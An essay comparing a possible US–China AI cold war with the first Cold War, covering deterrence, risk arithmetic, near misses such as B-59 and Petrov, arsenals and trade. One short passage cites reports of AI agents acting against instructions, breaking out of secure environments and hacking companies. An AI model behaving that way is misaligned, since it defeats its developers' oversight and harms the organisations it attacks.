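# Would a US–China Cold War over AI Be More Dangerous than the First Cold War?

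## The claim that a US–China cold war would be more dangerous

A cold war is a long rivalry in which major powers use every means short of direct war. The first, between the United States and the Soviet Union, lasted from the late 1940s until 1991, and for much of that time each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. Many officials and scholars see a second one forming between the United States and China, though other scholars and the Chinese government reject the label. Both countries have nuclear weapons and lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), which hardly figured in the first cold war. Experts disagree about whether AI makes the newer rivalry more dangerous than the first.

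Henry Kissinger argued at an online conference on 30 April 2021 that a US–China cold war would be more dangerous than the first. As adviser to President Nixon, he had prepared the American opening to Beijing in 1971. The McCain Institute's programme, *The Sedona Forum 2021* (2021), lists his session under the title "The World Disorder: Facing the China Challenge", with the former senator Joe Lieberman asking the questions.

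Kissinger said that high technology adds to the danger from nuclear arsenals, which had already given humanity the means to extinguish itself (Dawn, 2021). With AI, he said, people become the partners of machines, and the machines can develop their own judgement, which would be "of colossal significance" in a war between two high-tech powers. He also told Lieberman that the Soviet Union had military technology but almost no economic capacity, whereas China is a huge economic power and a significant military power that can develop its own technology (Grabien, *Henry Kissinger Warns of Risk of U.S.-China ‘Cold War’*, 2021). By comparison, the first Cold War was more one-dimensional, a contest mainly in nuclear weapons.

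The claim that this mix of strengths carries more risk than the first Cold War did is the reporter's paraphrase. Kissinger's quoted words mostly compare what the two rivals can do, and a stronger rival does not automatically make a rivalry more dangerous. He had supplied a link between strength and danger in 2019, when he placed the US and China in the "foothills" of a cold war. He said that, as two major economies, they were "bound to step on each other's toes all over the world", according to Caixin Global's *Kissinger Says U.S. and China Are in the ‘Foothills of a Cold War’*. More friction creates more occasions for a crisis, but how many of those crises would turn into wars remains an open question.

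Kissinger's later remarks were less one-sided than the 2021 headlines. Tristan Bove (2023) reported in *Fortune* that in May 2023 Kissinger said rivalries between powers of this type had historically always ended in military confrontation, but that mutually assured destruction and AI made the present case abnormal. Mutually assured destruction is a reason for restraint, while Kissinger saw AI mostly as a reason for alarm. Later that year, Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, called for an early summit on AI and judged that the nuclear era, despite its differences, was the best guide available to leaders. Kissinger therefore thought the danger was greater, but that the two governments could do something about it. His biographer, the historian Niall Ferguson, takes a similar view. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) calls the rivalry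 "Cold War II" and urges both sides to move quickly to arms control for AI.

The phrase "AI cold war" is a little older than the Sedona remarks. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, trace it to "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All", an article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer published in *Wired* in October 2018. Thompson and Bremmer warned against such a contest and wanted the two countries to cooperate. They referred to an essay on the dangers of AI that Kissinger had published in *The Atlantic* earlier that year. In January, Bremmer and Kupchan (2018), in *Risk 3*, had already listed a "global tech cold war" among the year's political risks. Kissinger's version is about war, but theirs was mostly economic: a race for breakthroughs, a struggle over whose equipment other countries would buy, and an internet splitting into national pieces.

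### The terms of the argument

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker's expected loss exceed its expected gain. Suppose a government expects to gain G from a nuclear strike and believes that retaliation, with probability r, would inflict a loss of L. It has reason to hold back as long as r × L is larger than G. Nuclear retaliation makes L so large that r need not be close to one. Kissinger and Allison add that the threatened side needs the will to retaliate as well as the weapons, since a threat that nobody believes doesn't change the attacker's calculation.

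A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Without one, r falls towards zero and, as American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* explains, the rival has more incentive to strike first. The United States therefore spread its weapons across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an attacker who could destroy one kind would still face the others. By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans. When both sides have a second-strike capability, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives it a central part in explaining why the two superpowers never fought a total war.

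Deterrence works against deliberate attacks, but it does less against inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side does something it did not expect the other to see as escalation. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, gives the example of a cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may want only to hamper the conventional forces, but the other government may conclude that someone is disabling its nuclear deterrent.

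A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. The rival responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight. Misjudgement makes the dilemma worse. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recounts that American policymakers sped up their nuclear missile programme in the late 1950s because they feared the Soviet Union was ahead, but by the early 1960s it was clear that the United States had been leading all along. Ferguson sees a similar dilemma in AI. The American developer Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, so that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Ferguson likens the American lead to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and considers China's fear of that lead rational.

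Such leads are in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, shows why governments care about such leads. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let an attacker crash any computer running the system. Anthropic expected rivals, foreign programmes and freely available models to match Mythos within six to 18 months, so a lead at the frontier does not last long.

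AI agents can do damage directly because they carry out multi-step tasks by acting on computers and networks, whereas chatbots only answer questions. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, cites several reports from September 2026 of agents that acted against instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. These are small instances of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop.

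### Three mechanisms and two replies

Writers who agree with Kissinger mostly rely on three mechanisms, and the most familiar is the speed of decision. Armed forces want AI partly so they can act faster than an opponent can decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) explains that leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they can think may choose riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning or authorising subordinates in advance to launch. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that shorter decision times also raise the chance of error and leave less time for a hotline call.

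AI is also dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) describes it as more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. A government watching a rival's AI industry therefore cannot easily tell commercial progress from military preparation. In *Stop the emerging AI cold war*, Garcia (2021) rates AI's dual-use risks much higher than those of nuclear arms because AI is already everywhere in civilian life.

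The remaining mechanism is the difficulty of verifying that each side is complying with an agreement. Nuclear weapons are physical objects that a rival can count, whereas Kissinger and Allison call the essence of AI "conceptual" and say its deployment is difficult to observe. If neither government can detect a breach, each has reason to suspect the other of cheating and to stay out of the agreement.

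The reply to these arguments is that nuclear deterrence still holds. In an interview recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told Rodriguez that AI cannot give any state total dominance while its nuclear-armed adversaries keep a secure second strike. Even a government with far better AI knows it would lose its cities in a nuclear war.

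Another reply is that the powers have learned how to manage a rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union had to invent hotlines, inspections and arms control as they went along, while the United States and China can build on these. They have taken first steps. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zee News (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI.

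There is little direct evidence to decide between these positions. Horowitz considers the use of AI in nuclear forces too recent for an empirical assessment and suspects that both camps may be right at different times. People tend to trust a new system too much at first and stop looking for its errors. Later, they can distrust it even though it has become reliable. Even *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which warns that an AI race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, grants that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational.

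### Four questions in place of one

Some of the disagreement comes from people using "more dangerous" to mean different things. The phrase can refer to how likely war is in a given year, how bad a war would be, whether catastrophe could come without war, or how well the rivals can correct mistakes.

The arguments from speed and deterrence both bear directly on the likelihood of war. If leaders can rely on their second strike, they have less need to hurry and faster machines matter less, but if they come to doubt it, those machines matter a great deal.

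A nuclear war could be more likely now than in the 1980s and still be less destructive, because there are fewer warheads. The American and Soviet arsenals together contained more than 60,000 weapons at their heights, while Ferguson puts today's world total at about 12,300 and notes that it is rising as China builds more. Even a fraction of today's warheads would be enough for a catastrophe. AI might add other harms. Kissinger worried in 2023 about machines that could impose pandemics, and Ferguson expects more accurate weapons to kill soldiers at a higher rate.

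The gravest danger in the first Cold War was a nuclear exchange, and catastrophe without war was a smaller concern. AI could cause such a catastrophe in at least two ways. Developers could lose control of a very capable system, or a small group could use one to make a lethal virus. Nuclear deterrence does little to prevent either, because a runaway program or a terrorist cell has no cities to lose in a second strike. Rivalry between countries can still make both more likely. According to Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War II*, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, fears that two countries in bitter competition will find it impossible to govern the technology responsibly. Someone could therefore believe that nuclear deterrence is as solid as ever and still think, for this reason alone, that the second cold war would be more dangerous.

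Correcting mistakes takes time, communication and knowledge of what the other side is doing. Washington and Moscow had time; 27 years passed between the first atomic bombs and the first treaty limiting missile launchers, in 1972. Kissinger and Allison think AI advances too quickly for negotiations of that length. They also point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of the bomb, so two presidents who agreed on a limit would still have to impose it on competing firms.

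### Small annual risks over forty years

Even a small yearly risk of war adds up over the decades that a cold war lasts. Suppose the chance that war breaks out is p in every year. The chance of getting through 40 years, roughly the length of the first Cold War, without a war is then (1 − p)^40, and the chance of at least one war is 1 − (1 − p)^40.

| Chance of war in any one year | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
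|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 55% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the actual risk, but they show why small disagreements about p matter. Two analysts who put the annual risk at 0.5% and 2% would both call war unlikely this year, yet the first would expect the rivalry to end peacefully and the second would think war slightly more likely than not. If AI raised the annual risk from 1% to 1.5%, a change nobody could measure, the risk over 40 years would go from 33% to 45%. At these levels, doubling the length of a rivalry raises the total risk nearly as much as doubling the annual risk.

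A constant p is a simplification, since the danger is concentrated in crises. Suppose a rivalry has 38 quiet years, each with a 0.2% chance of war, and two crisis years, each with a 10% chance. The chance of war over the whole period is about 25%, and the two crisis years alone would make it 19%. In such a rivalry, a technology that made crises harder to control could raise the total substantially even if it made no difference in quiet years.

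By the same formula, the fact that the first Cold War stayed cold is only weak evidence about the size of p. The probability of forty years without war is 82% if the annual risk is 0.5% and 45% if it is 2%, less than a twofold difference. The crises that nearly led to war may be better evidence.

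## How close the first Cold War came to nuclear war

The best-documented near misses of the first Cold War began with false alarms or misunderstandings rather than a leader's decision to attack. A submarine captain thought the fighting had already started, warning systems in both countries reported missiles that did not exist, and a NATO exercise alarmed some Soviet forces. Much of the evidence came out decades later, and some is still secret, so historians disagree about how dangerous several of these episodes were.

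### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. During the missile crisis, American ships hunted them and dropped practice depth charges to signal them to surface. Burr and Blanton (2002) point out in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

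On the night of 27 October one of the four, B-59, ran out of battery power and had to surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff. Arkhipov's only public account is a 1997 talk, published by the National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents. He recalled aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower with searchlights on, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire, and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. The captain was blinded and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that Savitsky could have dived on instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. It took a couple of minutes to see that the shots were going past.

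Arkhipov avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo, but Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, discussed it directly in a 2012 interview. According to Ketov, Savitsky believed that war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

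Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, remembered it differently. In his account, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the outburst came while the submarine was still submerged. Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans and die doing it, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov was on board but not on the tower, while Ketov was not on the submarine at all. The commanders' report of December 1962 does not mention the incident.

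The two versions of the story differ on whether Arkhipov and a blocked stairway stopped the captain from using his nuclear weapon or the captain largely stopped himself. Nor does anyone know how President Kennedy would have responded to a nuclear explosion among American ships. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, therefore went beyond the evidence when he told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World reported when the story became widely known in 2002. But in both versions a captain was ready to use a nuclear weapon, and neither government knew. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but it could not have helped a commander who was under water and cut off from both.

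### False warnings in the United States, 1979 and 1980

The United States relied on satellites and ground radars to warn of a missile attack. The satellites could detect the heat of a rocket motor, and the radars could detect the missiles themselves several minutes later. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, combined most of these data and sent the results to other command posts. A missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could have taken much less.

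At three in the morning on 9 November 1979, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a phone call saying that some 250 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account of that night by Robert Gates, who later became CIA director. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked his military assistant to confirm the launch. The assistant called back and reported 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he planned to call President Carter, the assistant called again to say that the other warning systems showed no missiles.

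By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says six minutes passed between the alarm and the satellites' failure to confirm it. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test had ended up on the live display, though Pentagon officials told the press that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, secretly complained to Carter. He was especially worried by press reports that top American leaders had not heard about the warning at the time.

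The false alarm of 3 June 1980 is better documented, because Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Carter an account of it within days. The table is based on that memorandum, *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980). Strategic Air Command ran the American bombers and land-based missiles.

| Minutes after the first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
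| 0 | 2 missiles at Strategic Air Command, quickly rising to 200; nothing at the other command posts | Officers began checking |
| Under 2 | | Strategic Air Command sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | 2,020 missiles at Strategic Air Command | |
| 12 | 200 missiles at the Pentagon, then 220 that had supposedly already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference, then a more senior one |
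| 32 to 33 | | The conference and the bomber alert ended |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980), found that officers at every command post had concluded within minutes that the warning data were wrong. No satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

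The cause was a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD could not see what it was sending because its own screens received their data by another route. Engineers installed a fix, but the error recurred on 6 June and bomber crews started their engines again.

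Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been anywhere near launching nuclear weapons. Their figures partly support this. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have been a threat to North America. Four went on to a more senior conference, and none reached the last stage, which would have involved the president. But four senior conferences are a small sample. If each of these had carried a one in ten chance of ending in a launch, there would still have been a 66% chance that all four ended safely.

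Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that the safeguards were as good as officials believed. He argues that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a period of serious political tension could have ended worse. A rough calculation shows why the timing matters. NORAD officials thought that faulty equipment might send out false data two or three times a year. Suppose it produces three false attack displays a year, and the chance of a real attack in a quiet year is 1%. A display is then 300 times as likely to be false as real, before anyone checks a sensor. In a week of crisis, suppose the chance of attack is 10%. The expected number of false displays that week is only about 0.06, so an officer who sees one should think it more likely real than false. An officer would therefore have had far more reason to believe the display caused by a faulty chip in June 1980 if it had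 appeared in October 1962.

The coincidence that Sagan feared was also plausible. One of the four senior conferences was held on 15 March 1980 because Soviet forces had launched four real missiles during a submarine exercise in the Pacific, and one appeared to be on an unusual course. The faulty chip began producing twos less than three months later.

In the late 1970s, American planners adopted the option of launching missiles while an attack was still under way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, thought this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

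### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked such reports. Sunlight was the likely cause of the false alarm, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite, the missile field in Montana and the sun had lined up, and high clouds reflected sunlight into sensors built to detect the glow of a rocket motor.

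Soviet radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning, and the new satellites were meant to extend that to perhaps 30. Petrov had about ten minutes to decide, according to an estimate in Russia Matters. He doubted the alarm mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that he also distrusted the satellites, which had only just entered service, and that the radars showed nothing unusual. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

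Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article, argues on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that Petrov's decision not to confirm the attack probably did not prevent a war. Soviet forces were organised to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and in the early 1980s they were only beginning to prepare for launching while under attack. In either case, Podvig writes, they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. The computer had also automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, which had at least three levels above Petrov's. At worst, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command that readied the missiles for retaliation. Podvig grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, and that Petrov did not know either.

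If Podvig is right about Soviet practice, the less famous American alarm of 1979 may have been the more dangerous of the two. It showed an all-out attack, which is what a real attack would have looked like, and the US government expected to decide before the first warhead landed whether to retaliate.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer was a yearly NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the change from conventional to nuclear war. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. A letter reprinted in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrects the often-repeated starting date of 2 November. The exercise came at a bad time, soon after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people on board, and just before new American missiles were due to arrive in Western Europe. New features that year included tests of new ways to send nuclear release orders,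 and some aircraft taxiing out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, according to documents that the National Security Archive has published.

The story that the Able Archer exercise nearly caused a war comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled telegrams suggesting that Moscow thought the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun. American intelligence reports declassified much later describe Soviet crews in Eastern Europe loading nuclear bombs onto several aircraft. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of this Soviet alert and advised against a matching American one. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that an advisory board to the president praised that choice in 1990 but found that Perroots had acted "out of instinct,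 not informed guidance". The board also concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger (quoted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*).

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Miles found no sign in the archives of the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that its leaders expected an attack or considered striking first. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war, and Soviet listeners monitored the circuits that would have carried a real order to use nuclear weapons. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed only domestic business at its next meeting, although it had held an emergency session over the Korean airliner.

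Miles also discusses Project RYaN, the Soviet programme for predicting a surprise attack from a list of warning signs, which many writers treat as the source of the panic. RYaN was still in development in 1983, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. East German intelligence officers distrusted the computer analysis it depended on. A senior party official in Moscow noted that American computers kept mistaking flocks of geese for missiles and thought a Soviet system deserved the same scepticism.

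The KGB's archives remain closed, and Miles acknowledges that the records of Moscow's allies, which he uses instead, are an imperfect substitute. When new documents on Perroots appeared in 2021, he replied in War on the Rocks that American intelligence reports cannot establish what Soviet leaders believed. That seems right, and it leaves the near-miss story weak where it concerns the leadership. The armed aircraft still matter, because commanders can bring two forces to high alert without either government intending a war, and Perroots may have helped to prevent that. The question may also become harder to settle. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the State Department has removed Able Archer records from a published volume of its official history, the first known case of its kind.

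### What Perimeter automated

Soviet leaders also feared a strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s they developed a system called Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand. The National Security Archive describes it as a semi-automatic system in which people still had to take the last step, though it is often described as a doomsday machine that could fire by itself.

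Perimeter allowed a few officers deep in an underground bunker to launch special command rockets under specified conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with a loss of contact with the political and military leadership. In flight, the rockets would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The system automated the detection of an attack and the transmission of the order, but the officers still had to decide whether to launch the rockets, with no superior to ask. Blair was uneasy that so few people held such power amid so much automation.

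Perimeter could have made nuclear war either more or less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so the system may have made it easier for Moscow to wait. But a fault in its sensors during a crisis would have left a few isolated officers to decide whether to launch. Perimeter also did little for deterrence while it was secret, because Washington could not take it into account. Without Russian records, outsiders cannot say how the system changed over time or how reliable it was.

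### Deterrence or luck

Many scholars think the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war because both understood what a nuclear war would do to them. To end the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev each accepted less than they wanted. Miles finds the same caution in 1983, when the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told a visiting American that war might come through miscalculation and called this the two countries' common foe. Miles thinks this shared understanding did much to prevent a war.

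The rival view is that leaders' restraint was not enough, and that the outcome depended on luck and a few individuals. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary during the Cuban crisis, came to reject the idea of crisis management, according to the CWIHP Bulletin (2024). In this view, the world was fortunate that Arkhipov was aboard B-59 and that the American alarms came in weeks of low tension. Even writers who avoid the word luck stress how much depended on people. Chatham House, the London institute, concludes from such cases that governments relied on humans as gatekeepers.

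The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. Petrov doubted his screen because an attack with five missiles made no sense when the Soviet Union could retaliate. Miles notes that the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once, which is hard to reconcile with a leadership expecting an attack at any moment. Deterrence had made a surprise attack so implausible that people suspected the equipment first. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, therefore considers the Petrov alarm more revealing about crisis stability than Able Archer. The exercise was a familiar annual event, so the calm response to it is weak evidence of how the two sides would have handled a worse shock.

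B-59 is the hardest case for deterrence. The threat of retaliation restrains someone deciding whether to start a war, but Savitsky, the submarine's captain, thought the war had already started. Retaliation gives little left to fear to a captain who expects to die anyway, or to any commander who wrongly concludes that deterrence has failed.

### Why survival proves little

Forty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence for deterrence than it might seem. Even at an annual risk of 2%, nearly half of all 40-year rivalries would pass without a war. And if such a war would leave no historians, every historian looks back on 40 years of peace, however high the risk was, and could easily credit the leaders' wisdom.

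This argument is strongest for the largest wars. A nuclear exchange confined to ships at sea or to one region would have left plenty of people to record it, so the absence of one is evidence that the risk of such a war was not very high. Near misses also provide evidence, but it is ambiguous. Each false alarm that officers caught is evidence both that the safeguards worked and that the system kept producing situations in which they were needed. Settling the matter would require knowing how often the same alarm would have ended differently in worse circumstances with another officer on duty.

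### The wars that were not cold

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly during the first Cold War, but they fought in or armed sides in wars that killed millions. Common estimates put the dead in the Korean War at two to three million. The war in Vietnam killed more than a million people and perhaps over three million, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan killed about a million. The two governments also armed opposing sides in Angola and elsewhere. Many of these wars had local causes and some would have happened anyway, but outside weapons and money made them longer and deadlier. Some strategists think nuclear deterrence made such wars more likely, because the two governments were afraid to fight each other directly and instead competed where the risk of escalation seemed lower.

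## How the two rivalries differ apart from technology

The two rivalries differ in ways that could matter more than AI. The United States and China have far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and they trade far more with each other. They also disagree about Taiwan, which China claims and the United States helps to arm.

### Smaller and less equal arsenals

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet stockpile grew until 1986, when it passed 40,700 by the Carnegie Endowment's estimate (2005). *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 and the Chinese one at about 620 at the start of 2026. The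 Soviet figure for 1962 in the table is a common estimate.

| Year | United States | Main rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 25,540 | about 3,300 (Soviet Union) | 8 to 1 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | over 40,700 (Soviet Union) | 1 to 1.7 |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 620 (China) | 6 to 1 |

The United States and China together have about 7% of the warheads that the superpowers had in 1986, so the worst war they could fight is smaller. But their arsenals are about as unequal as the American and Soviet arsenals were in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A government with a much smaller arsenal has more reason to fear that a first strike would disarm it, and so more reason to act quickly in a crisis.

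China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, which makes a hasty launch difficult. If a faulty chip in Beijing produced a false attack display like the American one of 1980, China could launch little within minutes. But this safeguard is weakening. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China may have up to 34 warheads deployed, and cites a Pentagon assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. China is also developing an early-warning system, which would protect its second-strike capability but also expose its officers to the kind of false alarm that Petrov faced.

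It is uncertain how fast China's arsenal will grow. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, but it appears to have simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. China added only about 20 warheads in 2025 and would need to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. American agencies have guessed too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China is heading for parity. Even 1,500 warheads by 2035, a projection that Pentagon reports have stopped repeating, would be less than half of today's American stockpile.

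Russia still has about 4,400 warheads, so American planners now have to think about two nuclear rivals at once. If they add weapons to deter both, Russia and China will each see an American arsenal larger than seems necessary to deter it alone.

### Trade and economic size

In 1989 the United States sold the Soviet Union goods worth $4.3 billion and bought $0.7 billion worth, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Trade in Goods with USSR*. This trade equaled less than a tenth of 1% of American GDP. The Soviet economy depended little on exports, which RealClearWorld's *Dropping the Cold War Framework in U.S.-China Competition* (2024) puts at about 3% of Soviet GDP for much of the period, with more than half going to Moscow's allies.

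American goods trade with China was about $415 billion in 2025, according to figures in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026). That is about 1.4% of American GDP and 2.2% of Chinese GDP, based on the IMF projections reproduced by Statistics Times (2025). As a share of American GDP, it is about 15 times as large as American trade with the Soviet Union was in 1989.

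These ties are loosening quickly. Goods trade between the two countries fell by 29% in 2025, and S&P Global reports that the United States bought 11% of China's exports that year, down from 19% in 2018. Each government has also used the other's dependence as leverage. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs steeply, and China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. They agreed on a truce that autumn.

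China is also a bigger economic rival than the Soviet Union was. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet economy, in its best years, was a little over half the size of the American one, and many economists now think even that was too high. At market exchange rates, China's economy is about 63% of the size of the American one. Adjusted for China's lower prices, which is closer to how analysts measured the Soviet economy, it is $11.7 trillion larger than the American one in the 2026 projections that Statistics Times (2026) relays.

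A strong economy can make a rivalry last, though it does not make a government want war. The first Cold War ended when the Soviet Union could no longer keep it up, and nobody can count on a similar Chinese collapse. If the rivalry lasted longer, a small annual risk of war would have more years to add up.

Some scholars also think the change in relative strength is dangerous in itself. Graham Allison, Kissinger's co-author in 2023, calls this the "Thucydides trap", in which a rising power threatens to displace the leading one and the strain makes war likely. Other scholars, cited by He and Heeks, find flaws in how Allison chose his historical cases. It is also hard to tell from the theory when the danger should peak, since China has already overtaken the United States by one measure and remains well behind by another.

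### Trade and the lesson of 1914

The argument that trade prevents war follows the logic of deterrence. War would cut off trade, a loss T that a government would suffer even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. The government therefore has reason to hold back as long as T + r × L is larger than its expected gain G. Where nuclear retaliation is likely, T is tiny compared with r × L. But trade could make a difference in a blockade or a short war at sea, where an attacker might believe r is close to zero.

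The standard counterexample is 1914, when Britain and Germany went to war despite being among each other's best customers. A few years earlier, the British writer Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* that a war between modern economies would not pay even for the winner, and he was largely right about the cost.

Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu replied in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that World War I began with Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which were not close trading partners. Alliances then drew in the western powers, whose economies were more entwined and which had settled several earlier crises peacefully. By that standard, the present looks safer than 1914, because China, Taiwan and the United States all trade heavily with one another.

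The political scientist Dale Copeland offers a less comforting theory in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He thinks leaders respond to the trade they expect in the future. A state that needs imports and expects to lose them may decide to fight before it grows weaker, as Japan did in December 1941, a few months after the United States cut off its oil. If Copeland is right, the 29% fall in trade in one year is a bad sign that outweighs the reassurance of the remaining $415 billion. Gartzke and Lupu's account fits 1914 well, but Copeland's seems the better guide to the US and China, because both governments are trying to depend less on each other.

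### Alliances and ideology

For forty years NATO and the Warsaw Pact kept large armies facing each other across Germany. The United States and China have no such front. The United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia. China has one only with North Korea, though in February 2022 it declared a partnership "without limits" with Russia.

Many governments try to avoid choosing between the United States and China. He and Heeks describe how South-East Asian states took varying positions on the Chinese company Huawei's mobile networks without joining either camp, and even Japan and South Korea hesitated to fully back American sanctions on Chinese firms. Looser blocs leave fewer allies who could drag the two powers into a war. They also make it harder for Beijing to predict who would help defend Taiwan, and a government that expects its opponent to stand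 alone may take more risks.

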